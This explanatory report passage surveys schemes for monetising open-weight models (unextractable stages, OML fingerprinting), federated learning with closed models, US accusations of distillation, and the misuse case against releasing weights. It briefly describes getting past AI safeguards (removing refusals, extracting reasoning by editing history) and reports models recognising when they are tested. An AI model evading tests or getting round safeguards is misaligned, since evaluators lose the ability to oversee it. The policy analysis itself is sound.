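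An attacker might also work out the missing transforms by sending the same text through the model at two different times and comparing the numbers that pass between the stages. Long and colleagues consider this attack impractical and easy to block, but if it worked, the excludability ratio would fall almost to zero.

### What the tests measured

Long and colleagues tested UPMs on small models, in simulations on a single machine. Applying 10,000 transforms to Llama 3.2 1B and to Qwen 2.5 0.5B barely changed their predictions. With one transform every 30 seconds, running the Llama model took about 3% longer and used about 10% more graphics memory and 0.1% more network traffic.

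Training with transforms took 1.6% more time and less than 1% more memory. Three sizes of GPT-2, an older language model, finished with a loss within 0.01 of that from ordinary training. This overhead is low enough to be practical, though delays between real machines could add to it.

Long and colleagues also tested what an attacker could do with a complete set of mismatched stages. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of words the model is choosing between at each point (lower is better). A Llama 3.2 1B assembled from such stages had a perplexity above 60,000, about as bad as an untrained model. Fine-tuning it to a perplexity of 20 took at least 60% of the compute needed to train a new model to that level, which gives an excludability ratio of about 0.6.

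That ratio could be lower for a large model. The test measured the training needed to reach a perplexity of 20, not to match a fully trained model. It also treated every layer as a separate stage, so the attacker had to repair a mismatch between each layer and the next. Stages in a real network contain several layers each, so there are fewer mismatches, and repairing them might take less training. Someone may also find a better attack than ordinary fine-tuning. The 60% figure comes from one kind of attack on one small model, so it isn't a reliable minimum.

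### What Pluralis has trained so far

Pluralis has shown that strangers can train a larger model by splitting it into stages across their machines. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko et al., 2026) describes a 40-day run in May and June 2026 that produced Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion weights. Machines from 330 contributors took part, with about 60 connected at a time. Each machine held only one stage, so a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory was enough to join, whereas the Covenant-72B run had relied on data-centre chips.

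Per unit of computing power, the network processed tokens at 63% of the rate of a comparable data-centre run. The loss is real but fairly small for a network of consumer machines that kept joining and leaving.

The run didn't test whether a network can keep its model from being copied. Pluralis ran the first and last stages and saved copies of all the stages in cloud storage, so it had access to every part of the model. Avraham and colleagues write that the run "was not decentralized". The run also used AdamW, a common training method that Long and colleagues avoid because it keeps a running record that the transforms can't update.

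Pluralis Research's *What is Agora?* doesn't list UPMs among the methods behind its system. It lists one later run, a September 2026 test that trained a 13-billion-weight model on 62.4 billion tokens, about an eighth as many as were used for Pluralis-8B.

The run showed that the threat is realistic. Of the 208 internet addresses that Pluralis admitted, 106 joined again later. Most were probably participants just reconnecting, but an attacker rejoining to collect a different stage each time would look much the same.

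### Fingerprints and surprise checks

A network that hides the weights can't serve customers, such as hospitals with private records, who want to run the model on their own machines. In *OML*, Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024) look for a way to give customers the model and still charge for each use. Ideally, the model would work properly only when a request came with the owner's signed permission.

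Payment is very hard to enforce when many parties hold the model. If the software checks for permission before it runs the model, anyone who has the files can delete the check. Encryption that lets a computer work on scrambled data would be secure, but it makes the work roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times slower. OML 1.0, the version that Cheng and colleagues consider ready for use, therefore tries to detect unpaid use afterwards instead of blocking it.

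Oh, Tyagi and Viswanath (2025), in *Training AI to be Loyal*, explain how this works on the platform of Sentient, the organisation behind OML:

1. The owner fine-tunes the model to give particular answers to thousands of secret questions. Each pair of question and answer is a fingerprint.
2. A company that wants to host the model signs an agreement, puts down a deposit and receives the weights.
3. For every request from a user, the host asks the platform for a signed permission. The platform counts these permissions and charges for them.
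4. Auditors, called provers, pose as ordinary users and ask the host's service one of the secret questions.
5. If the service gives the fingerprint answer and the host has no permission for that request, the host loses money under the agreement.

The questions have to look ordinary, or a dishonest host could filter them out. The answers have to be unusual enough to identify the model, but not so strange that learning them damages it. In an invented example, the question is what to pack for a rainy week, and the answer begins with "slippers" where most models would say "umbrella". Each fingerprint works only once, because a check reveals it to the host.

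If a host skips the permission for a share *a* of its requests, the chance that *n* checks will catch it at least once is

chance of being caught = 1 − (1 − *a*)^*n*

A host that hides 5% of its requests has a 99.4% chance of being caught in 100 checks. One that hides 1% has a 63% chance, and the owner would need about 300 checks to raise that to 95%. Fine-tuning can also erase fingerprints. If half of them are erased, the chance of catching the host that hides 5% in 100 checks falls to about 92%.

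The number of fingerprints that fit in a model depends on the method. Cheng and colleagues added about 1,000 to a model with roughly 7 billion weights before its accuracy fell noticeably. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, added more than 24,000 to a slightly larger model with little loss of accuracy. In both studies, at least half of the fingerprints generally survived ordinary fine-tuning. When Nasery and colleagues started with 8,192, about 5,000 remained, enough for 13 checks a day for a year.

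However, one matching answer is weak evidence. Nasery and colleagues choose each answer at random from three unlikely candidates, so an unrelated model could match up to a third of the time. The chance is usually much lower in practice, but an owner should still want several matches before taking a host's money. If more than 15 of 20 answers match, the chance of a false accusation is below 0.1%, though checking them uses up 20 fingerprints.

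Several hosts could also work together. If each copy of the model has different fingerprints, the hosts can run their copies side by side and refuse any question on which the answers differ. Nasery and colleagues counter this by putting each fingerprint in a random selection of copies, so some fingerprints are in all the cheaters' copies. In their tests with three cheating hosts, about 500 fingerprints per copy made it almost certain the owner would identify at least one of the hosts. Running three copies also triples the hosts' computing bill, which limits how much they can gain.

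OML is harder to enforce when models are used privately. Auditors can test a public service, but they can't send questions to a model that a company uses only internally. Honest hosts also have to contact the platform for every request. In the version that Oh and colleagues describe, the host sends the user's whole question, which defeats much of the purpose of running the model privately. Cheng and colleagues propose sending only a coded version that doesn't reveal the text. Either way, a host that can't reach the platform has to stop serving customers or break its agreement.

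### How an ordinary licence compares

A developer can also publish its weights and rely on a legally enforceable licence to charge for their use. Llama 3's licence requires companies with over 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission, which Meta can refuse or charge for. This affects so few companies that its main use is to stop Meta's largest rivals from benefiting for free. A developer that needs income from its model would have to charge ordinary hosts as well, as Moonshot hoped to do in its talks with cloud companies.

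| | UPMs | OML 1.0 | Restrictive licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What others receive | One stage each | The whole model, after signing an agreement | The whole model, usually as a download |
| What discourages unpaid use | Stages from different times don't fit | Secret checks and lost deposits | Legal action |
| Unpaid use inside a company | Blocked, unless someone extracts the model | Hard to detect | Hard to detect |
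| Added running cost | About 3% more time and 10% more memory in a small test | Almost none, apart from a permission for each request | None |

A licence alone is probably enough for large hosts. A few big cloud companies sell much of the world's computing, and they keep accounts that a developer can ask to audit and have a lot to lose in court. Fingerprints are more useful against small or anonymous hosts that a developer would struggle to find. They can also provide evidence that a host has broken a licence, a use that Nasery and colleagues suggest for models with restricted licences, such as Llama.

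Licences and fingerprints don't help much when the contributors don't trust any single owner. Someone has to hold the full weights to license or fingerprint them, and the other contributors have to trust that party to share the income. UPMs are meant for this case, which may justify their greater complexity.

A developer can also tighten the terms for later versions, a risk that *Project Greenhouse* (2026) raises for organisations that build on open weights. The developer could attract users with free early versions and then charge for better ones. The price it can charge depends on how much better the new version is than the old one and than other models that people can download for free.

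### Whether such models are open

*A Third Path* (Long, 2025) argues that Protocol Learning offers every benefit of open source with a "single compromise": nobody ever sees the full weights. But many people choose open models because they want the weights. Without them, customers of such a network have roughly the same access as customers of a closed model, and they lose that access if the network shuts down.

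Protocol Learning could be more open in another way, because its code and training data can be public, which few open-weight developers allow. Outsiders could then study what went into the model and, with enough chips, repeat the training. Contributors could also have a say in how the model develops. "Openly developed" would be a fairer description than "open source". Oh and colleagues describe OML more carefully, calling access to its weights "semi-open".

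Long also claims that Protocol Learning makes models easier to audit than releasing the weights does. This is true of the training data but not of the finished model. Long and colleagues acknowledge that UPMs prevent people from inspecting or disabling the weights, which rules out some safety tests.

### Whether either scheme can pay for a frontier model

Excludability protects a seller only from copies of its own model, and customers can always choose a different one. A Protocol Learning network would have to compete with free models such as Kimi. Any data centre can host those models efficiently, whereas the network's machines would have to pass every request across the internet. The network's model would need to be clearly better than the free ones, or better suited to a particular kind of work.

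Suppose a network spent $100 million on training and earned the same 24.6% gross margin as Zhipu's API business. It would need about $400 million in sales to repay the training cost. With new models coming out every few months, it might have only a year or so to earn that. Contributors would pay for chips and electricity long before they knew whether the model would sell. They could sell their credentials early, but buyers would expect a discount for taking on the risk.

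Customers can also train their own copy of a model on its answers, a method called distillation. Neither scheme prevents this, and the 60% figure for UPMs doesn't account for it. Cheng and colleagues prove that no version of OML can be perfectly secure against someone who can buy unlimited answers. An owner can limit how many answers each customer buys, but that also limits the owner's income. Developers of closed models have the same problem, so distillation isn't a reason to prefer an ordinary API.

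Neither scheme has yet paid for a frontier model. Pluralis raised $7.6 million in start-up money (Weiss, 2025), far less than a leading model costs to train. Training Pluralis-8B took about 3 × 10²² operations, less than 1% of the estimate for Kimi K2.5. Interest was high at that scale, with requests to join from 612 internet addresses, about two-thirds of which Pluralis turned away. But lending a graphics card for a few weeks is a much smaller commitment than buying a rack of data-centre chips in return for a share of future sales.

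Sentient hasn't had to pay to train a large model from scratch. It made Dobby, which Oh and colleagues present as the first "loyal" model, by fine-tuning two Llama models whose weights Meta had already given away.

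## Using closed models in a shared network

A developer that wants to keep its weights private can still let a shared network use its model through an API. The network's members can combine the model's answers with those of other models, tune it jointly, or train a separate model on its outputs. The table starts with the options that leave the group owning the least. The last row covers organisations that want to keep their data private but will share a module trained on it.

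| Option | What members send | What the group gets | Who owns the result | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining answers | Requests, to each provider | A rule for choosing or mixing answers | The group | API charges on every request |
| Shared prompt | Examples to the provider, prompts to the group's server | A better prompt | The group | Many trial requests |
| Shared adapter | Examples to the provider, adapters to the group's server | An add-on for one model | Depends on the contract | Tuning fees |
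| Distillation | Questions, to the provider | A separate model | The group, if the provider's terms allow it | Answers and training |
| Private modules | Trained modules, to the group | A larger open model | Each member owns its module | Training, and more computing per answer |

### Combining answers

A network that combines answers has to decide how much to trust each model. Yang, Tavakoli and colleagues (2025), in *Online Federation For Mixtures of Proprietary Agents with Black-Box Encoders*, work out a method for forecasts of changing numbers, such as exchange rates. Each member, or agent, has a private model that makes a forecast at every step. A server combines the forecasts:

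combined forecast = *w*₁ × forecast 1 + *w*₂ × forecast 2 + …

Once the server knows the true value, it finds the weights *w* that would have minimised

(true value − combined forecast)² + *κ* × (*w*₁² + *w*₂² + …)

and uses them for the next forecast. The weights must add up to a fixed total, such as 1, and *κ* discourages extreme ones. Suppose two agents forecast 10 and 14, the true value is 9 and *κ* is 1. The best weights are 1.17 and −0.17, which give a combined forecast of 9.33. The negative weight means that the server bets against the second agent, which helps if that agent keeps making the same kind of mistake.

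The agents also adjust, each changing only the last layer of its model. Yang and colleagues have each agent reduce the error of the combined forecast instead of its own. They calculate the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no agent could do better by changing only its own choice. In tests with five transformer agents on five data series, this method reduced the squared error by 43% to 88% compared with agents that each improved alone.

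However, the agents share more than their forecasts. Finding the equilibrium requires the numbers that each model passes to its last layer, and in the tests every agent sent these to the server. Commercial APIs usually hide such numbers because they can help people copy a model. The method also relies on averaging outputs, which works for forecasts but not for essays.

For text, a group could use exponential weighting, a standard method that needs only a measure of how badly each model has done so far:

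weight = *e*^(−rate × loss) ÷ the sum of this quantity for all models

With losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 and a rate of 2, the numerators are about 0.67, 0.37 and 0.17. Dividing each by their total gives weights of about 0.56, 0.31 and 0.14, which the server could use as the share of requests to send to each model. At a rate of 10, the first model would get 95% of requests. A high rate favours the model that currently has the lowest loss, while a low rate lets the server keep testing the others in case they improve.

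This method ignores what each request is about. A router instead reads the request and picks a suitable model, but it can choose badly. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) tested routing between a general model and three specialists. On maths questions, the maths specialist scored 50.4 when it answered everything. When a router chose among the four models, the score was 41.5 with one language model as the router and 21.5 with another.

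Routing is cheaper than mixing. If three models each cost one cent per request, querying all three costs three cents, while routing the request to one of them costs one cent plus the small cost of choosing which one.

### Tuning a prompt together

Members can also use their private data to find a prompt that makes a closed model better at their shared task. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *FedBPT*, do this with a soft prompt, the string of numbers that some APIs accept before the user's words. Ordinary training uses the model's gradients, which show how to change each number to reduce the error. A closed model doesn't reveal its gradients, so FedBPT searches by trial and error:

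1. The server sends every member a starting point of 500 numbers and a range to search around it. A fixed formula expands the 500 numbers into a full soft prompt.
2. Each member tries five random variations on its own examples and moves towards the ones with the lowest loss. It does this eight times.
3. Each member sends back its new numbers, its search range and its loss.
4. The server combines the half of the results with the lowest losses into the next starting point.

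This search can mislead a member whose data is one-sided. When more than 90% of a member's news articles were on one topic, the search found a prompt that made the model name that topic every time. Sun and colleagues therefore also test each prompt on sentences with some words replaced at random:

score = loss on real sentences ÷ loss on altered sentences

Lower scores are better. A prompt that always produces the same answer might have a loss of 0.2 on both, for a score of 1. A prompt that makes the model use the text might have losses of 0.3 and 1.5, for a score of 0.2.

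Sun and colleagues tested FedBPT on RoBERTa, a small language model, with ten members whose data differed. Together, the members had only 40 labelled examples per category. The last column shows the most accurate of the methods that need the weights.

| | Handwritten prompt | FedBPT | Training with access to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 83.6% | 86.5% | 87.2% |
| News topics | 75.8% | 81.0% | 86.1% |
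| Yelp reviews | 88.4% | 90.8% | 91.6% |
| Data sent per member per round | None | 4 KB | 120 MB |

FedBPT achieved between half and four-fifths of the improvement possible with access to the weights. The 4-kilobyte figure counts only the 500 numbers, but the search range also includes how each pair of them varies together. Sending the full range would take about 2 megabytes, which is still a sixtieth of what the other method sends.

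The number of requests could be a bigger problem. In the film-review test, each member had about eight examples, so one round took 320 requests, or 640 with the altered sentences. A hospital with 10,000 records would need 800,000 requests, and the provider would receive a complete record in half of them.

FedBPT also can't tune a model whose API accepts only text. Some of the alternatives reviewed in *On the Evolution of Federated Post-Training Large Language Models* (2025) search for prompts made of ordinary words instead. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Textual Gradient Work in Federated Learning?*, have a language model improve the prompt. The model answers a member's question, compares its answer with the correct one, criticises the current prompt and rewrites it. If the model keeps failing to convert units, for example, the new prompt might include an instruction to check them.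 Members send their rewritten prompts to a server, which merges them into one.

Merging prompts is the hard part, because prompts joined end to end can become too long for the model, while a summary can lose important details or become too dense to follow. Chen and colleagues got better results by instructing the summarising model to spread the information evenly. But accuracy fell sharply when they split a task among more members, which is a serious weakness in a method for large groups. With three members working on different reasoning tasks, accuracy ranged from 72% to 86% depending on the settings. Most of these tests used Llama-3.1-8B, and a stronger closed model might merge prompts better.

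Members can read a written prompt and remove private details before sharing it. They can also take it to another provider, but *Open LLMs are Necessary for Current Private Adaptations* (Hanke, Blanchard and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that a transferred prompt doesn't work as well as one tuned on the new model.

### Sharing an adapter

An adapter can change a model more than a prompt can, but the provider has to allow adapters. Agrawal and Mayer describe, but don't test, a way for a group to share one. Each member trains an adapter for the provider's model and sends only that adapter to the group's server, which merges all the adapters and returns the result.

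Adapters are small enough to exchange often. A grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights contains about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA, the most common kind of adapter, represents the change to that grid as the product of two thin grids. If each is 8 numbers wide, together they contain 65,536 numbers, 1/256 as many as the full grid.

Averaging members' thin grids separately gives the wrong answer, because the grids take effect by being multiplied together. Suppose one member's grids are the numbers 2 and 3, with an effect of 6, and another's are 4 and 1, with an effect of 4. The average effect is 5, but the averaged grids are 3 and 2, which have an effect of 6. FlexLoRA, a method that Agrawal and Mayer cite, merges the effects first and then splits the result into thin grids again.

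The provider would have to let members download their adapters and upload the merged one, or merge the adapters itself. It would also process all their training examples. The group's work would depend on the provider keeping the same model available. OpenAI withdrew two GPT-3 models in early 2024, so Hanke and colleagues had to use the replacements in their experiments. Any adapter trained for the old models would have become useless. If the models had been open, their users could have kept running the old versions.

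### Training on a closed model's answers

With distillation, the group trains a model on a closed model's answers. The group can then run its own model without the provider, or publish its weights.

The answers are cheap compared with training a leading model from scratch. At an assumed price of $20 per million tokens, 10 billion tokens of answers would cost $200,000.

The terms of use of the large American developers generally forbid customers from training competing models on their models' answers. To train a general-purpose model on these answers, a network therefore needs the developer's permission, which the developer could sell. The terms are harder to enforce against someone who never agreed to them, such as a researcher who finds the answers in a public dataset.

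In a joint advisory in September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of breaking such terms: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (Z.AI) (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). According to the agencies, these companies had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They allegedly used proxy services to get around geographic restrictions, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers to save money.

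The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. This claim is more plausible for post-training than for development as a whole. Even Covenant-72B trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, so a few billion tokens of answers would be a tiny part of a large model's training text. Post-training uses much less text, and good examples of reasoning matter more there.

China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). It promised countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. The US agencies also describe distillation as a legitimate research technique, but they object to the scale of the copying and how the companies got access.

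By mid-October, the US government had not responded to distillation by adding any Chinese open-weight developer to its Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations it names. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) describes technical measures that American companies have taken instead. For example, Anthropic stopped users from editing a conversation's history, which had helped some of them extract the model's reasoning. This change also affects honest customers who had other reasons to edit the history.

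These measures may already be working. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Zhipu missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights. Zhipu did release a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that month. One unnamed source blamed the GLM-5.5 delay partly on better safeguards against distillation, and Zhipu did not immediately comment. If the source is right, open models have stayed close to the frontier partly by learning from closed ones, and they could fall further behind as the safeguards improve.

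### Keeping the data private instead

FlexOlmo, which Shi and colleagues developed mainly at Ai2, lets organisations contribute to an open model without showing anyone their data. It is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains several alternative sets of weights, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token:

layer output = sum of (router's weight for each chosen expert × that expert's output)

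Developers normally train the experts and the router together on all the data. In FlexOlmo, the data owners work separately:

1. Ai2 trains a public model with 7 billion weights on public text.
2. Each data owner makes a version with two copies of the public expert in every layer. It freezes one copy and trains the other on its private text.
3. The owner also trains a list of numbers that tells the router which kind of text suits the new expert.
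4. Someone collects the new experts and their lists into one model. The router compares each token with the lists and picks the best four experts.

The experts fit together because each was trained to work with the same public expert. An owner can withdraw by having its expert and list deleted, and the rest don't need retraining. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news but did about as well as before on unrelated tasks.

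Withdrawal works only on copies that the group controls, because anyone who has downloaded the full model can keep the expert. An owner could keep its expert on its own computers, but the model would be extremely slow. It has 32 layers, and each layer needs the previous one's output. If every layer required a 50-millisecond exchange with the owner's computers, generating a single token could take 1.6 seconds.

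Shi and colleagues compared FlexOlmo with other ways of combining a public model and specialist models for maths, code and educational text. The table gives average scores over 24 tasks.

| Method | What members share | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Public model alone | Nothing | 36.9 |
| Maths specialist alone | One model | 42.5 |
| Routing each request to one model | Answers | 40.0–40.8 |
| Averaging the models' weights | Weights | 39.6–42.2 |
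| Averaging the models' word probabilities | Probabilities | 43.4 |
| FlexOlmo | Trained experts | 47.8 |
| Joint training with the same computing | All the data | 46.3 |
| Joint training with twice the computing | All the data | 51.5 |

FlexOlmo did better than every method that combined finished models, and routing did worse than using the maths specialist for everything. FlexOlmo also beat joint training with the same amount of compute, but that run covered only half the data. With twice the compute and all the data, joint training was clearly better than FlexOlmo, so keeping the data separate still reduces performance.

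With seven private experts, FlexOlmo raised the public model's average score from 42.4 to 52.4, a 24% increase. Shi and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 41%, which doesn't match these averages. About half of the gain came from maths and code, where the public model had scored only 8.2 and 1.1. Most of the "private" datasets were stand-ins made from public text, so real company or hospital data could give different results.

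An owner can probably afford to train an expert. Training the public model took 512 H100 chips three days, or about 37,000 chip-hours. Each expert trains on a twentieth as much text, in a model about 1.6 times as large, so it should take roughly 3,000 chip-hours, or about $12,000 at $4 per chip-hour. Using several experts also increases the computing needed for each answer. A version with three experts needed 2.5 times as much per answer as an ordinary model of the same base size.

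Sharing an expert can still reveal some of its training data. Shi and colleagues gave the model the openings of 10,000 maths documents from the training data and checked whether it could continue them almost word for word. It did so for 0.7% of them, compared with 0.1% for the public model, which had not been trained on them. Shi and colleagues expect 0.7% to be near the upper limit, because the maths expert was trained on its data three times. At the same rate, though, a hospital with 100,000 records could expose about 700. They recommend that owners of sensitive data use differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no single record has much influence.

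FlexOlmo can't include an existing closed model such as Claude, because every expert has to start as a copy of the public model. FlexOlmo is useful for an organisation whose data is more valuable than its models.

### Whether closed models belong in federated learning

Agrawal and Mayer argue that closed models defeat the main purpose of federated learning, because the provider has to receive members' text in readable form to process it. A member can protect the prompt or adapter it sends to the group and still reveal every training example to the provider.

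Their other main objection is that members lose autonomy. In federated learning, members normally decide how to train the model and own the result. With a closed model, the provider decides which methods members can use, and its policies can exclude some members. Members also don't know what instructions the provider adds to their requests, which makes the model's mistakes harder to explain.

Agrawal and Mayer conclude that federated learning should focus on open-source models, but their reasons mostly support a weaker requirement. By their own analysis, privacy and autonomy don't depend on whether the original training data is public. Members need the weights, enough technical information to use them and a licence without troublesome restrictions, and many open-weight models meet these conditions.

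Open models expose members to more attacks. A dishonest member can poison the shared model with harmful updates, and an attacker may be able to reconstruct training examples from honest members' updates. A group that shares only prompts faces fewer of these attacks. Members using an open model can choose their own defences, but they need people who know how to run them.

The first argument for using closed models is that they are often more capable. In late 2026, open models still trail well behind them on private tests such as Amazon's coding tasks. Agrawal and Mayer accept that closed models are often better but say that models such as DeepSeek come extremely close, which overstates the current ability of open models.

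Members also need no special hardware to use closed models. Agrawal and Mayer reply that free software has made open models easier to host, and that members can fine-tune medium-sized ones on a single graphics chip. But the open models closest to the frontier are much larger. Even compressed to half a byte per weight, Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up 1.5 terabytes, far more than one chip can hold. A small hospital therefore probably can't have an open model that is both easy to run and close to the frontier. In *Ten Challenging Problems in Federated Foundation Models*, Fan, Gu and colleagues (2025) likewise note that many organisations lack the experts and computers that open models require.

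Finally, a provider can promise in a contract not to store customers' data or train on it. It can support that promise with trusted computing, in which special hardware hides data even from the machine's operator. Agrawal and Mayer object that the data still leaves the member's control. This objection is decisive if the law or a patient agreement forbids sharing the records, but weaker for an organisation that already stores the same records with a cloud company under a similar contract.

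### What privacy costs with each kind of model

Hanke and colleagues compared open and closed models that had to learn from private data under differential privacy. The guarantee limits how much one record can change the results:

chance of a result with the record ≤ *e*^*ε* × chance without it + *δ*

A smaller *ε* gives more privacy, and *δ* is a small allowance for failure. Most of the tests used an *ε* of 8, which is a loose limit. It allows a result to be almost 3,000 times more likely with the record than without it, although real differences are usually much smaller.

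For the open models in the table, Hanke and colleagues trained adapters with added noise. For GPT-4 Turbo, they divided the private examples among about 100 prompts, sent each question with every prompt, and added noise when combining the answers. The summary scores measure overlap with human-written summaries.

| Task | Model | Score | Training cost | Cost of 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
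| Judging film reviews | GPT-4 Turbo (closed) | 95.9% | $0 | $138 |
| Judging film reviews | Llama 3 8B (open) | 96.0% | $27.60 | $0.78 |
| Summarising conversations | GPT-4 Turbo (closed) | 33.4 | $0 | $3,419 |
| Summarising conversations | Vicuna 7B (open) | 40.2 | $11.28 | $6.19 |

The open models performed at least as well as the closed ones and cost much less. Across four classification tasks, the best closed model, Claude 2.1, averaged 84.5%, compared with 90.3% for Vicuna 7B. The method used with GPT-4 Turbo also protected privacy less. It hid private examples from people who saw the final answers, but the provider still received the examples and the questions.

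Another method hides the examples from the provider by using a local open model to write a protected prompt for the closed one. It averaged 81.4% with GPT-3 Davinci. Anyone who can run the local model could fine-tune it instead. Vicuna 7B, which wrote the prompts in this test, scored 90.3% after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model would also keep users' questions private.

These results are a weaker argument against closed models in general. The models are old, the tasks are fairly easy, and each test had a single data owner instead of a group. Most of GPT-4 Turbo's cost came from asking every question about 100 times. If each question were asked once, 10,000 film reviews would cost about $1.38, and Llama 3's savings would cover its training cost only after about 460,000 reviews. The estimates for open models also leave out the cost of staff and idle machines.

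A group could use both kinds of model, keeping sensitive work on a shared open model and sending only its hardest requests to a closed one. Members could remove private details from those requests first, but this can make the answers worse. Fan and colleagues describe a mathematical result for protected prompts:

*a* × privacy leakage + loss of usefulness ≥ a fixed amount

where *a* is a constant. If *a* were 1 and the fixed amount 0.5, cutting the leakage to 0.1 would mean a loss of usefulness of at least 0.4. A programmer can often rename the customers in a piece of code without changing the problem. A doctor who asks about an unusual case may have to include the very details that identify the patient, so that request should stay on the open model even if its answer is worse.

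## The misuse argument against releasing weights

The privacy that makes an open model suitable for patient records also suits criminals. Someone who runs a downloaded model on private machines can ask it for help with a scam or a cyberattack, and the developer never sees the request. Critics of open release have built a broader argument on this, in four steps:

1. A developer can't undo a release. It can take down its own files, but people who have already downloaded them can keep their copies and pass them on.
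2. People who hold the weights can cheaply remove the refusals that a model learned in training.
3. The developer can't monitor how people use the model, so it can't spot a criminal and close the account.
4. A released model can become more capable than it was when the developer tested it, because anyone can train it further or connect it to better tools.

Critics conclude that if a model could help someone cause severe harm, its developer should keep the weights private, at least at first.

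A closed model can be withdrawn after release. In June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5, according to RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a commentary from a British defence think tank. No government could suspend access to Kimi K3 in this way, because its weights have been public since July.

Some monitoring is still possible, because running a leading open model takes expensive hardware. RUSI estimates that renting enough chips for one costs £31,000 to £34,000 a month. A criminal who can't afford that has to use a hosting company, which can see the requests. But when RUSI checked the published documentation of five prominent hosts, none described a safety filter that every request and answer must pass through.

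The fourth step can happen quickly. Harvey trained Kimi K3 further to make its legal model, which it released within about five weeks of the weights coming out. A criminal group with enough money and skill could train a model for fraud in the same way.

### From a general warning to a red line

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues gave an early full statement of the argument in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They accepted that open-source software had done far more good than harm, and that the AI models of the time were probably not capable enough to enable the most extreme harms. But they expected later models to differ from ordinary software. When volunteers find a bug in a program, the maintainers can usually fix it and send out an update. Flaws in a model take longer to find and are harder to fix, and a criminal who benefits from a flaw has no reason to install the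 fix.

Seger and colleagues therefore recommended keeping some highly capable models private "at least initially". Developers could release them in stages or give researchers supervised access. Releasing the weights might become safe later, once society had stronger defences.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that publishing weights that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than a rival superpower stealing them. A superpower already has weapons scientists and reasons not to start a pandemic, whereas a terrorist group may have the intention and lack only the expertise. The paper proposes an international agreement not to release the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist. Virologists could still use such a model through its developer after an identity check.

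Hendrycks and colleagues think AI companies can't realistically keep their weights safe from the most capable states, so the aim is to keep them from smaller groups. How much this achieves depends on how many people want to cause mass harm and are held back mainly by a lack of knowledge. Nobody has measured that number well.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), makes no policy recommendations, but it contains some of the best evidence for critics of releasing weights. In 2025, several companies tested new models and couldn't rule out that they would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies released the models with extra safeguards. An open-weight developer with the same test results couldn't count on such safeguards staying in place. Bengio and colleagues also report that models increasingly recognise when they are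 being tested, so tests can miss dangerous abilities. If such an ability is discovered after release, the developer of a closed model can respond.

### The reply from marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, agree that developers can't recall open models and can barely monitor them, but reply that this doesn't show how much harm a release adds. A model that describes a dangerous virus adds little risk if the same description is on Wikipedia. The relevant measure is marginal risk, which is the extra risk compared with closed models and other existing tools.

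They set out six steps for estimating it. The last column of the table summarises their answers from early 2024 for one threat, the use of AI to find flaws in software.

| Step | What the analyst has to establish | Answer in early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would do what, and with what resources | Hackers, from individuals to states, search for flaws they can exploit |
| 2. Existing risk | How much danger there is without open models | Attackers already have automated tools and need only one flaw |
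| 3. Existing defences | What already limits the harm | Several layers of security, defenders' own searches, rewards for reporting bugs |
| 4. Marginal risk | What open models add | No known case of criminals using them successfully for this |
| 5. Ease of defence | Whether defences can adapt | Defenders can search with the same models |
| 6. Uncertainty | Which assumptions could turn out wrong | Defenders keep better access to the best tools, and use them |

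Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low in this case. They also applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, from email scams to biological weapons, and found six of them incomplete. On their own, these studies didn't show that open models had made society less safe, though they weren't necessarily wrong.

### Cyberattacks in late 2026

The answers for cyberattacks have changed since 2024. Any assessment has to specify the threat, because a model that is good at finding flaws may be bad at exploiting them. Recent tests apply to a criminal who has already broken into a small company's network and wants a model to carry out the rest of the attack.

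The existing risk of misuse is higher than in 2024, and mostly comes from closed models. RUSI cites a Google report from May 2026 about criminals preparing to exploit a previously unknown software flaw in a mass attack, probably with AI's help. RUSI also finds that most documented criminal use of AI has involved closed models. Lawfare describes a single hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. Releasing weights removes the protection of supervised access, but that protection already fails to stop some criminals.

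However, counts of known cases are biased toward closed models, because their providers can see misuse and publish reports about it, while nobody has a similar view of open models on private machines. The 14-company case is less affected by this bias because the investigators, OALABS Research, worked from the hacker's own files, but it involves only one hacker. According to Lawfare, open models were already speeding up expert attackers' work by July 2026 but couldn't run whole campaigns alone.

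Companies already use defences that work against both human and AI attackers. Bengio and colleagues list extra login checks, networks divided into sections so that an intruder can't reach everything, and offline backups. Many small companies have few of these.

Government tests provide the best evidence of what open models add. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is a joint evaluation by the British and American government institutes that test AI models. It used two main tests:

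- ExploitBench gives a model 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack. The most serious result is running the attacker's own code on the target.
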